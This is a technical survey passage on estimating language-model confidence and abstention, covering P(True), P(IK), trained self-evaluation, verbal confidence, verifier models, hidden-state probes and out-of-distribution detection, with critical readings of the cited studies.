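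A model can choose well among listed options just by comparing them. A system that abstains must also recognise when every option is wrong. To test this, the researchers replaced the last option in MMLU questions with "none of the above". Accuracy fell sharply and calibration worsened. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely, and adding 20 solved examples to the prompt didn't help.

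Judging one answer at a time worked better. For each BIG Bench question, the researchers took the correct option and one random wrong option and asked the model to label each separately as "(A) True" or "(B) False". The largest model was well calibrated here too, except for probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

### How the score works

P(True) applies the same format to an answer that the model has written. If the model has answered "Sydney" to the question about Australia's capital, the new prompt reads: "Question: What is the capital of Australia? Proposed Answer: Sydney. Is the proposed answer: (A) True (B) False. The proposed answer is:". For a question $x$ and a proposed answer $a$, the score is the probability that the model continues with the first option:

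$$P(\text{True}) = p(\text{(A)} \mid x, a, \text{prompt}).$$

Asking the model whether its answer is true takes one extra pass and almost no extra text. If an API returns no probabilities, one can ask several times and use the share of "True" replies instead. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) tests both this variant and the one that reads the probability directly.

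Judging its own answers is probably harder for a model than judging a test-writer's options. The model wrote "Sydney" because it assigned that answer a high probability, and the same error can affect its judgment of whether the answer is right. A base model also has no explicit way to tell whether it or someone else wrote the proposed answer.

A second version of the prompt lets the model compare several answers. The software samples five answers at temperature 1, lists them all as "brainstormed ideas", and then asks whether one of them is true. Kadavath and colleagues note that this resembles self-consistency, and the resemblance may be closer than they suggest. In all six worked examples in their fixed prompt, a true answer appears three times among the five ideas and a false one appears only once. A model could therefore reproduce every example by counting repeats, without judging whether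 an answer is true. It is unknown how much of the benefit comes from counting.

### What it achieved on Anthropic's models

The tests used TriviaQA, arithmetic problems, GSM8K, HumanEval and Lambada, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. The model judged a full written solution for GSM8K and a full program for HumanEval.

With the fixed prompt, which the paper calls "zero-shot" although it contains six examples, the largest model's scores noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones but were poorly calibrated. Many scores were close to 0.5, and almost all the arithmetic answers scored above it, so a threshold of 0.5 would have let nearly all of those answers through. Replacing the fixed examples with 20 judged answers from the task itself improved calibration more than AUROC. An operator who uses P(True) only to rank answers may therefore gain little from grading 20 examples.

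Showing the model five samples significantly improved results on trivia, arithmetic and Lambada, where answers are short, but helped less with programs and written solutions. Combining five samples with 20 examples gave the best Brier score on every task. On GSM8K and HumanEval, however, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 seemed more accurate with the fixed prompt than with 20 examples, possibly because the examples for those tasks are so long.

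Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were substantially more accurate than answers overall, and this margin grew with model size. Kadavath and colleagues take the growth as a sign that checking improves faster than answering. The margin alone is weak evidence for that, because it also depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. If 5% of all answers are right, then 17% of the accepted answers are right, a margin of 12 points. If 30% of all answers are right, the margin is 33 points, although the judge is no better. An experiment in which models judged each other's answers provides better support. Larger models were better judges, and the answers of smaller models were easier for every model to classify.

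### Why did another group find it so weak?

Kuhn and colleagues found that P(True) performed far worse than semantic entropy on TriviaQA and CoQA. It scored so low that they left it out of one chart to keep the other lines readable. The set-ups differed in many ways, and a later test by Farquhar and colleagues differed from both.

| | Kadavath and colleagues | Kuhn and colleagues | Farquhar and colleagues |
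| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Anthropic base models | OPT base models | LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral chat models |
| Largest size | 52 billion | 30 billion | 70 billion |
| Judged examples in the prompt | 20, or 6 fixed ones | 10 | up to 20 |
| Temperature of the samples | 1 | 0.5 worked best for entropy | 1 |
| Answer to be judged | a random sample | a high-probability answer | a low-temperature answer |
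| Compared with semantic entropy | no | yes | yes |

P(True)'s performance could depend heavily on which answer the model is asked to judge. A random sample may be an outlier, such as one "Sydney" in a list with four "Canberra"s, which a model shown the list can easily reject. A high-probability answer is more often the model's usual answer, so its errors are harder to detect. The OPT experiments therefore gave P(True) a harder test, regardless of how good the models were.

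Kuhn and colleagues write that they computed P(True) as the probability of "True" as the next token. In the format they reproduce, however, the model should write "(A)" next. If their code followed the description literally, it measured the probability of a token that doesn't belong in that position, which could have weakened the P(True) score. They also looked for the best temperature for the entropy scores but report no such search for P(True).

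Other results suggest that the choice of model explains much of the difference. In *Adaptation with Self-Evaluation to Improve Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023) tested P(True) on OPT again. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.52 on CoQA, 0.57 on TriviaQA and 0.49 on SQuAD, compared with 0.71, 0.78 and 0.68 for semantic entropy. Using the 30-billion-parameter model didn't help, as P(True) scored 0.51, 0.46 and 0.54, still close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

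P(True) did better on the newer chat models, with up to 20 examples. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.698, about the same as for string entropy but well below the 0.790 for semantic entropy. They add that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive in very capable models. They showed the model all the sampled answers, so their version of P(True) needed as many samples as semantic entropy. It also needed labelled examples.

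The two original papers don't contradict each other. Kadavath and colleagues showed that P(True) carries useful information in their models, before semantic entropy existed, and Kuhn and colleagues showed that it carries little in OPT. Later results favour semantic entropy on open models of up to 70 billion parameters, but none of these experiments compares the two measures on Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model or on any model close to today's best. The result may also depend on the wording of the prompt, since *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the reliability of such self-reports depends strongly on the prompt and on how one extracts the score.

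### Training the judgment

If prompting doesn't get a useful judgment from a model, training might. Chen and colleagues' method, ASPIRE, does this in two stages without changing the model's own weights. Both stages use *soft prompts*, short sequences of learned vectors (here, 50 vectors each) that the software adds to the input.

The first soft prompt improves the model's answers on the task. The software then generates ten high-probability answers to each training question and labels as correct those that closely match the reference. The second soft prompt learns to make the model give a high probability to the word "correct" after a right answer and to "wrong" after a wrong one. For a right answer $a^+$ and a wrong answer $a^-$, training reduces

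$$-\log p(\text{correct} \mid x, a^+) \;-\; \log p(\text{wrong} \mid x, a^-).$$

Because the second soft prompt comes into play only after the model has answered, it can't change the answers. The final score combines the learned judgment $P_c$ with the length-normalised probability $\bar p$:

$$g = (1-\alpha)\log \bar p + \alpha \log P_c, \qquad \alpha = 0.25.$$

Suppose one answer has $\bar p = 0.9$ and $P_c = 0.2$, while another has $\bar p = 0.7$ and $P_c = 0.9$. Their scores are −0.48 and −0.29, so the less probable answer ranks higher.

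The table gives AUROCs for the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model. Every row uses the first soft prompt, so the answers are the same throughout.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| P(True) without training | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Learned judgment alone | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
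| ASPIRE, both combined | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Training turned the model's judgment of its own answers from useless to good, but on TriviaQA it was still worse than the answer's probability alone. Combining the two scores worked best on all three datasets, so they must contain partly different information. The gain for users is smaller than the AUROCs suggest. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the accuracy of released answers rose by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points over the best alternative. ASPIRE needs to generate only one answer per question when in use.

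These figures come from training on 50,000 questions per dataset. Chen and colleagues write that 2,000 are enough to beat the untrained model's scores by a large margin. Most of that margin comes from better answers. With 2,000 questions, the AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.792, compared with 0.789 for predictive entropy on the untrained model. With 1,000, the AUROC on CoQA was 0.67, below the 0.71 for semantic entropy without any training.

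They also conclude that self-evaluation by prompting is ineffective for "high capacity" models. Their evidence comes from OPT with 30 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish this for more capable models. Their table omits results for semantic entropy and answer probability on the larger model, so it doesn't show that a small model with ASPIRE beats a large model with a good untrained score. The largest model they trained had 2.7 billion parameters.

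### Confidence in words and percentages

A model can also state its confidence in words, as in "897, 61% confident". This requires no access to probabilities, and users can read the result directly. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to do this on arithmetic. They divided the problems into narrow types, such as additions with a given number of digits, and measured how often GPT-3 was right on each type. They then used that percentage as the target confidence for every answer of that type. An easy problem like 10 × 10 could get a low target because GPT-3 usually failed at two-digit multiplication.

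The researchers trained the model on addition and subtraction, then tested it on other kinds of problem. For comparison, they trained another copy of GPT-3 to predict "True" or "False" after its answer, which is a trained form of P(True). The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The constant score comes from giving every answer the same confidence, using the value that worked best on the training problems.

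| Score | Problems with several right answers | Multiplication and division |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated percentage | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Trained true/false probability | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Normalised probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Constant score | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence was clearly best on questions with several right answers, such as "name a prime below 208", because the probability of any one answer is low. On multiplication and division it was slightly worse than the constant baseline. Lin and colleagues measured calibration but didn't report how well the percentages rank answers. The training targets depended only on the type of problem, so training didn't directly teach the model to tell which of two similar sums it had got wrong. Choosing which questions to answer requires that distinction when the questions are all alike.

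Assistant models can output a confidence level without special training. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) prompted five of them to give an answer and a probability in the same reply. They compared these probabilities with self-consistency over ten samples, using another model to identify matching answers. The last two columns give the area under the accuracy-coverage curve on TriviaQA, where higher is better.

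| Model | ECE, agreement | ECE, stated | Area, agreement | Area, stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.869 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.950 | 0.937 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.915 | 0.839 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.865 | 0.793 |

Stated confidence was better calibrated in all five models but gave the larger area in only two. The two methods can produce different answers, so the area also reflects how accurate those answers are. Even so, these results give an operator no general reason to prefer stated confidence for choosing which questions to answer, except that it takes one reply instead of ten. Stated confidence had the larger area in four of the five models on TruthfulQA, where samples often agree on a popular misconception. For GPT-4, the area was 0.622 with stated confidence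 and 0.462 with sampling.

Asking for several guesses, each with a probability, often improved calibration further. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, asking for four guesses instead of one cut ChatGPT's ECE from 0.234 to 0.065 but raised the area only from 0.744 to 0.763. P(True), estimated from repeated replies, did worse than agreement among samples on all three question sets that Tian and colleagues used with ChatGPT. On TriviaQA, the area for P(True) was 0.826.

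*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) is less encouraging about stated confidence. It reports that assistant models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage. The entropy of the model's token probabilities in a single pass separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the stated percentages did.

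Larger models have this problem too. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some unanswerable by design. The most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and several models had worse Brier scores than a random guesser who states the true odds of guessing right. Their stated confidence was therefore a poor estimate of the probability of being right, though it might still be useful for ranking answers.

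Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the cause inside three open models. They trained linear classifiers on the models' activations and found two orthogonal directions, one that tracks whether the answer is likely to be right and another that tracks the confidence the model states. Moving along one direction leaves the other unchanged. The models therefore held information about their accuracy that their stated confidence largely did not reflect. Adjusting the activations so that the stated confidence matched the internal estimate substantially improved calibration. Reasoning through the problem while stating a confidence made calibration worse, which fits Tian and colleagues' finding that written reasoning didn't help.

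Even after a model is trained to report its confidence, its stated confidence can still be less reliable than a measure based on sampling. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) compared models trained to state confidence with models scored by how much their sampled answers agree in meaning. On four question sets, including TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the stated scores ranked questions less reliably than the agreement scores.

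### What does a second model add?

A separate model may detect an error that the first model misses in its own work. The prover-verifier study by Sedoc and colleagues allows a direct comparison because it included a version in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended and challenged its own answer in a single reply. The table shows the results on the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, along with those for self-consistency, which released an answer only if all eight samples agreed.

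| Selector for Sonnet 4.6 | Coverage | Released answers right | Withheld answers right | Model calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet challenges itself | 63% | 83.9% | 70.3% | 1 |
| Haiku 4.5 verifies | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% | about 3 |
| Haiku must challenge at least once | 65% | 89.9% | 60.9% | about 6 |
| All eight samples agree | 72% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 8 |

Sonnet accepted all its own answers until the prompt required at least one challenge. With the same requirement, the smaller Haiku released slightly more answers and made fewer errors among them. The comparison is imperfect because the self-check had to fit into one reply. Self-consistency had higher coverage and accuracy than this stricter verifier. The verifier's main advantage over self-consistency is therefore that it uses less compute, and this advantage is largest when no challenge is required.

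Combining the two selectors is more promising, because they make different mistakes. All eight samples agreed on 142 questions, and the stricter verifier also accepted 107 of those answers. Of the 107, 96.3% were right, compared with 77.1% of the 35 it didn't accept. The verifier caught 8 of self-consistency's 12 confident errors, but also withheld 27 right answers. Requiring more agreement couldn't have caught those errors, since all eight samples already agreed.

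The verifier has to know enough to ask useful questions. When Haiku checked Sonnet's answers on Humanity's Last Exam, only 15.2% of the answers it accepted were right, compared with about 22% of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. When Gemini 3.1 Pro checked GPT-5.5's answers, it accepted 52% of them, and 59.0% of those were right, compared with 31.0% of the rest. Both models changed between these runs, so the improvement can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

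Even the stronger pair was unreliable in some subjects. In mathematics, 76.7% of accepted answers were right, compared with 27.6% of the rest. In engineering, accepted answers were right less often than the rest (31.2% compared with 55.6%), though there were only 25 questions. An operator would need to test the verifier on graded questions from each subject to find such a reversal before relying on it.

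## Can a model tell from the question alone whether it will answer correctly?

P(IK) requires only the question, whereas the free-text signals in the previous sections all require at least one written answer. Kadavath and colleagues trained their models to predict, before writing anything, how often their own attempts at a question would be right. A system can use this score to decline a question or send it to a stronger model after one pass over the prompt.

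### Training the predictor

The training labels come from the model's own record. For each question, the software drew 30 answers at temperature 1 and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". For a question with $k$ right answers, the average loss for a prediction $p$ is therefore

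$$-\frac{k}{30}\log p \;-\; \left(1-\frac{k}{30}\right)\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p = k/30$. The copies act as a graded label, so the model learns to predict a success rate.

The predictor is the language model itself with an added *head*, a small output layer that produces a score between 0 and 1 at every token. The researchers used only the score at the last token of the prompt, in both training and testing. They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head. They also tried training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains on new tasks in early experiments.

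P(IK) takes little compute to use, but setting it up requires 30 graded answers for each training question, a training run and access to the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes those weights, so the model that predicts success differs slightly from the one whose answers were used to make the labels. An operator would have to keep both models or check that the answers haven't changed.

A score based on the question alone is the same for every answer to that question. If a model is right in half its attempts, P(IK) should be 0.5 whether the answer it writes is right or wrong. P(True), which takes the answer into account, can in principle distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But P(IK) has an advantage over agreement among samples, because its labels come from an answer key. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" 30 times out of 30 would have a self-consistency of 1 and a P(IK) target of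 0.

A model can have a high success rate on a question without having the relevant knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, in which the model must name a composite integer (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. Picking an integer at random would succeed about three times in four, so P(IK) could be 0.75 for a model that can't recognise a composite number. That value is still suitable for deciding whether to answer, since it matches the chance of being right, but it could mislead someone who takes it as evidence of what the model knows.

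### Why ranking can transfer when calibration doesn't

The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model. One version was trained only on TriviaQA, and the other on the first four tasks in the table. The Python task is to complete functions from public code so that they pass their tests.

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
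| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The second version was trained on the other four tasks, so only GSM8K tests how well it transfers to a new one. Its AUROC on GSM8K was 0.752, compared with 0.624 for the trivia-only version, which suggests that varied training data help with new kinds of question. The trivia-only version ranked arithmetic problems very well but was much weaker on the other new tasks. Transfer generally improved with model size.

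When the task changes, the head's scores can still rank questions well even if they are no longer calibrated, because a new kind of question may shift all the scores together. The head computes a raw number and converts it into a probability. If the new task lowers every raw number by 2, predictions of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50 become 0.55, 0.24 and 0.12. The order is the same, but a system that answers only when the prediction is above 0.6 would now answer none of the three questions instead of two.

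The version trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on new tasks. On Lambada, its confidence scores were uniformly low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every question a score of 0.5. Training on four tasks changed the error on GSM8K from underconfidence to overconfidence, so an operator can't assume whether a threshold will lead to too many abstentions or too many wrong answers. The GSM8K Brier scores also look better than they should, because the model failed most of the problems and low predictions were usually right.

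A few labelled examples from the new task can correct the scale of the predicted probabilities. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (*Generalized Correctness Models*, 2025) trained a predictor on the graded answers of eight models and applied it to a new dataset. It ranked answers better than a predictor trained on that dataset, and was as well calibrated after an adjustment using 5% of the new data. This predictor read the answer as well as the question, but the adjustment would work the same way for P(IK).

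### Articles and hints

P(IK) also depends on other information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although training had included no such articles. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

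The researchers did a similar test with GSM8K, adding part or all of a worked solution as a hint. Longer hints generally raised P(IK). Hints taken from the model's own wrong solutions also raised it, but less than correct hints did. Hints from unrelated problems lowered it, so the score doesn't rise just because the prompt contains more text. The article test is weaker evidence because they report no comparison with irrelevant articles.

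### Self-knowledge or difficulty?

A predictor could do well on TriviaQA just by recognising hard questions, without any information about which questions this particular model can answer. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same design but different training text. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality collection, and the other on one pass through it along with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. On the TriviaQA test set, A alone answered 650 questions correctly, and B alone answered 826 correctly.

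Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. If both scores measured only how difficult the questions were for both models, they would have been higher on the same group of questions. Each score therefore contains some information specific to its model, but the differences are small.

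This information could come from A's record rather than from inside the model. A's predictor was trained on that record, so it could have learned, as an outside observer could, that A is bad at geography questions, for example. The researchers therefore fine-tuned each model to predict both its own record and the other model's.

| Starting model | AUROC, predicting A's record | AUROC, predicting B's record |
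| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

B predicted its own record better than A did, but A predicted its own record no better than B did. A simple explanation is that B is a better starting point for predicting either record, by an amount $g$, and that each model has an advantage $s$ when predicting itself. B's lead over A is then $g - s$ on A's record, which is about 0, and $g + s$ on B's record, which is about 0.026, so $g$ and $s$ are both about 0.013. A self-prediction advantage of that size would make little difference to abstention, and with only one pair of models it could be noise.

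### Reading the hidden states directly

Later researchers found that much of this signal is available without fine-tuning the model. At each layer, the network represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*. A *probe* is a small classifier that takes the hidden state of an unchanged model as input. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used one of the simplest kinds. They averaged the hidden states at the end of questions that the model went on to answer correctly, $\mu_+$, and incorrectly, $\mu_-$. The score of a new question with hidden state $h$ is its position along the line between the two averages:

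$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_+ + \mu_-)\right)\cdot(\mu_+ - \mu_-)}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}.$$

They trained the probe on TriviaQA for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the same labels whose only input was a separate model's text embedding of the question. They also asked each model to state its confidence. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six models.

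| Test questions | Probe | Text embedding | Stated confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On familiar questions, the text embedding predicted correctness slightly better than the probe on the model's own hidden states. The probe did better on most new topics, which suggests that the hidden states contain information that the wording doesn't. But the text embedding did better for Qwen 2.5 7B on Olympic medals, and Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence did better than its probe on arithmetic. Every method was close to chance on GSM8K. Similarly, P(IK) trained on trivia did much worse on GSM8K than on simple arithmetic.

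The probe already performed robustly when trained on only 160 labelled questions, and with 2,560 it performed as well as with the full training set of 48,540. Some of this apparent success may have little practical value, however. The researchers counted "I don't know" replies as wrong, and the questions that received them tended to have the lowest scores. Withholding those replies would not help a system, because they already decline to answer.

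### How much comes from the question's wording?

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well one can predict a model's errors without looking inside it. They gave each question to a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer correctly. The AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

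The classifier can use several shortcuts. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing, and a model may be much better at one subject than another. Some answer keys are also incomplete. One lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, so a correct answer naming another of his fields counts as wrong, and the classifier may learn to predict errors on that type of question.

On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the AUROC was 0.826 with the small encoder and 0.888 with a probe on Llama's hidden states, so most of the probe's AUROC above chance was available from the question alone. When the training and test questions came from different subject areas, the figures fell to 0.576 and 0.703, and the probe's lead grew. An operator can still use cues in the question while the mix of questions stays the same, but the score may stop working when users start asking about something else.

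Seo and colleagues tested a simpler signal. They told the model to answer in one word and averaged the highest probabilities for the first token. On ParaRel with separate subject areas, this method outperformed the probe, with an AUROC of 0.731 compared with 0.703. The probe did better on questions that call for long explanations, at 0.686 compared with 0.623.

Comparisons with weak baselines can make a probe look more informative than it is. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports that a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length, which is only one sign of difficulty. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that, for logic problems, a baseline of four simple features, including the number of premises and prompt length, beat every hidden-state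 probe on new data. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved the prediction of correctness by at most about three percentage points over prompt features.

### Predicting uncertainty instead of correctness

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* also offers a reason for the small gain. An answer's correctness depends on the world as well as the model, so the hidden state may not represent it. The spread of the model's possible answers depends only on the model and the prompt.

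Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained a linear classifier to predict from one hidden state whether semantic entropy is high or low. To label each training question, they sampled ten answers and computed the count-based semantic entropy. Training needs no answer key, and the trained probe needs no extra samples. It could predict semantic entropy from the last token of the question, though slightly less well than from the end of an answer.

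On the datasets used for training, probes that predict semantic entropy identified wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On new datasets they did better, by 8 to 11 AUROC points for three small models giving short answers. For full-sentence answers, the advantage was 2 points with Llama 2 70B and 6 with Llama 3 70B. These comparisons used hidden states from the end of the answer, so the advantage may not hold for predictions from the question alone. The probes also identified wrong answers less well than semantic entropy computed from samples. Even a probe that predicts semantic entropy perfectly would miss mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

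Like P(IK), the probe responded to added information. Supplying supporting passages for TriviaQA raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted chance of high entropy also fell, although its training data included no passages. But probes can also rely on shortcuts to predict entropy. On the biomedical set BioASQ, probes on even the early layers of this model predicted entropy very well, probably because they could identify yes-or-no questions, which have few possible answers.

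Small non-linear probes trained to predict correctness may transfer better to new question sets than conventional probes. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained such probes on TriviaQA and tested them on two other question sets with three models. The probes beat conventional ones in five of the six settings. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained only on code could detect false statements in ordinary text, but were much less well calibrated there than on code.

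### Does a model know more about itself than an outsider does?

If P(IK) and probes measure self-knowledge, a model should predict its own errors better than another model can. But when Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open models on graded answers in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Mistral 7B learned to judge LLaMA 2 7B's answers better than LLaMA 2 7B did. The fine-tuning used small add-on matrices that leave the original weights in place, and about 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. On questions without answer options, fine-tuning worked much better than a probe on the unchanged model.

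These predictors saw the answer as well as the question, so Mistral may just have learned more of the facts. Kapoor and colleagues tested how much the answers mattered by replacing them with wrong ones during training while keeping the original labels. Predictors trained this way did much worse than those trained on the real answers but still about as well as the ordinary probe, so a substantial part of the signal came from the questions.

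Xiao and colleagues removed this advantage by hiding the answer, as P(IK) does. They trained Llama 3 70B to predict which MMLU questions it would answer correctly, and its predictions were right 77.6% of the time. Qwen2.5 72B scored 78.2% on the same kind of task. But Llama 3 70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so predicting success on every question would score about as well as either model. The similar scores are therefore weaker evidence against self-knowledge than they appear. It would be more informative to compare how well each model ranks questions by how likely they are to be answered correctly.

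Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, made that comparison with probes on the question, predicting each model's success from its own hidden states and from those of other models. On full test sets, a model's own states had no consistent advantage. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the other. The researchers therefore also tested the probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong, as Kadavath and colleagues had done with A and B.

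On these factual questions, probes trained on a model's own states did better than outside probes in nearly every comparison, mostly by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC when averaged over layers. The advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew towards the later ones, which is consistent with it reflecting whether the model has retrieved a fact. Mathematics showed no such advantage. Even for facts, the published figures imply that a model's own probe had an AUROC of only about 0.5 to 0.6 on the disputed questions. The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage, because a sign that the other model will succeed now leads to the wrong prediction. Models seem to have some private information about their factual knowledge, but too little to help much with abstention.

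Results on other kinds of self-prediction are mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted how they would behave in nine tests, such as whether they would give in to pushback. Even when they saw the test items, their predictions correlated only weakly with their behavior (0.24), about as well as predictions about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28). *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped predict its behavior more than other models' explanations did. Neither result concerns factual correctness, so they don't settle the question for P(IK).

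### Models that reason before answering

Predicting success from the question is harder when the outcome depends on reasoning that hasn't happened yet. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested probes on GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, using competition mathematics. Probes on the question predicted the model's success less well when it reasoned more. The hidden states still represented how difficult the problems were for people, but that difficulty became less useful for predicting which ones the model would get wrong.

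Another option is to predict correctness after the model has started reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on cases where the model had written 48 tokens without stating an answer. A probe on the hidden states reached an AUROC of 0.758 in predicting whether the eventual answer would be right, compared with 0.515 for surface features of the text. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain. A separate language model, fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the visible text, did better than the probe.

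## What if the input is unlike the data the model was trained on?

Both P(IK) and MaxProb can mislead on unfamiliar kinds of question. Another approach is to measure how unfamiliar the input is. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the model's training data. Ren and colleagues built a score for detecting such inputs to summarisation and translation models, then tested whether it also helps identify good outputs.

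### Perplexity misses a change of source

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned the summariser, PEGASUS, on XSum, a set of BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries, then gave it texts from other sources. Articles from CNN, the Daily Mail and 38 other publications are a *near* shift, because they are still news. Reddit stories, forum threads and casual chats (the SAMSum set) are a *far* shift. The news sets also share many more words and phrases with the BBC articles than the other three sets do.

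Perplexity was usually lower on the model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles than on its summaries of BBC articles, so high perplexity did not reveal the change of source. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random text from the new source gets a more unusual score than a random BBC article, was 0.424, below the 0.5 expected by chance. A summary with low perplexity can still be useless. A common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted", which the model wrote for a story about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police. It got the lowest possible human rating.

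Perplexity did no better in translation. For a model trained on English–French sentence pairs from WMT15, a standard translation collection, perplexity had AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine other test sets. Averaging perplexity over ten dropout passes raised the summariser's AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles only to 0.497 and required ten times the computation.

### Relative Mahalanobis distance

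Both models have an *encoder*, which reads the input, and a *decoder*, which writes the output. Each produces a vector of numbers for every token. Ren and colleagues averaged the final-layer vectors, $h_i$ for the $L$ input tokens and $g_i$ for the $T$ output tokens, to get one embedding for each text:

$$z = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} h_i, \qquad w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} g_i.$$

They then fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to the embeddings of the training inputs. With mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the *Mahalanobis distance* (MD) of a new embedding is

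$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

This is a squared distance, scaled so that a deviation counts for less in directions where the training data vary a lot. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021), by some of the same researchers, had found that MD often fails in classifiers when the new inputs resemble the training data. The remedy is to fit a second Gaussian to a broad background collection and subtract the distance to it, $\text{MD}_0$. The result is the *relative Mahalanobis distance* (RMD):

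$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z) - \text{MD}_0(z).$$

A text can be far from both Gaussians because it is unusual in ways unrelated to its source. Subtracting one distance from the other removes much of what they share.

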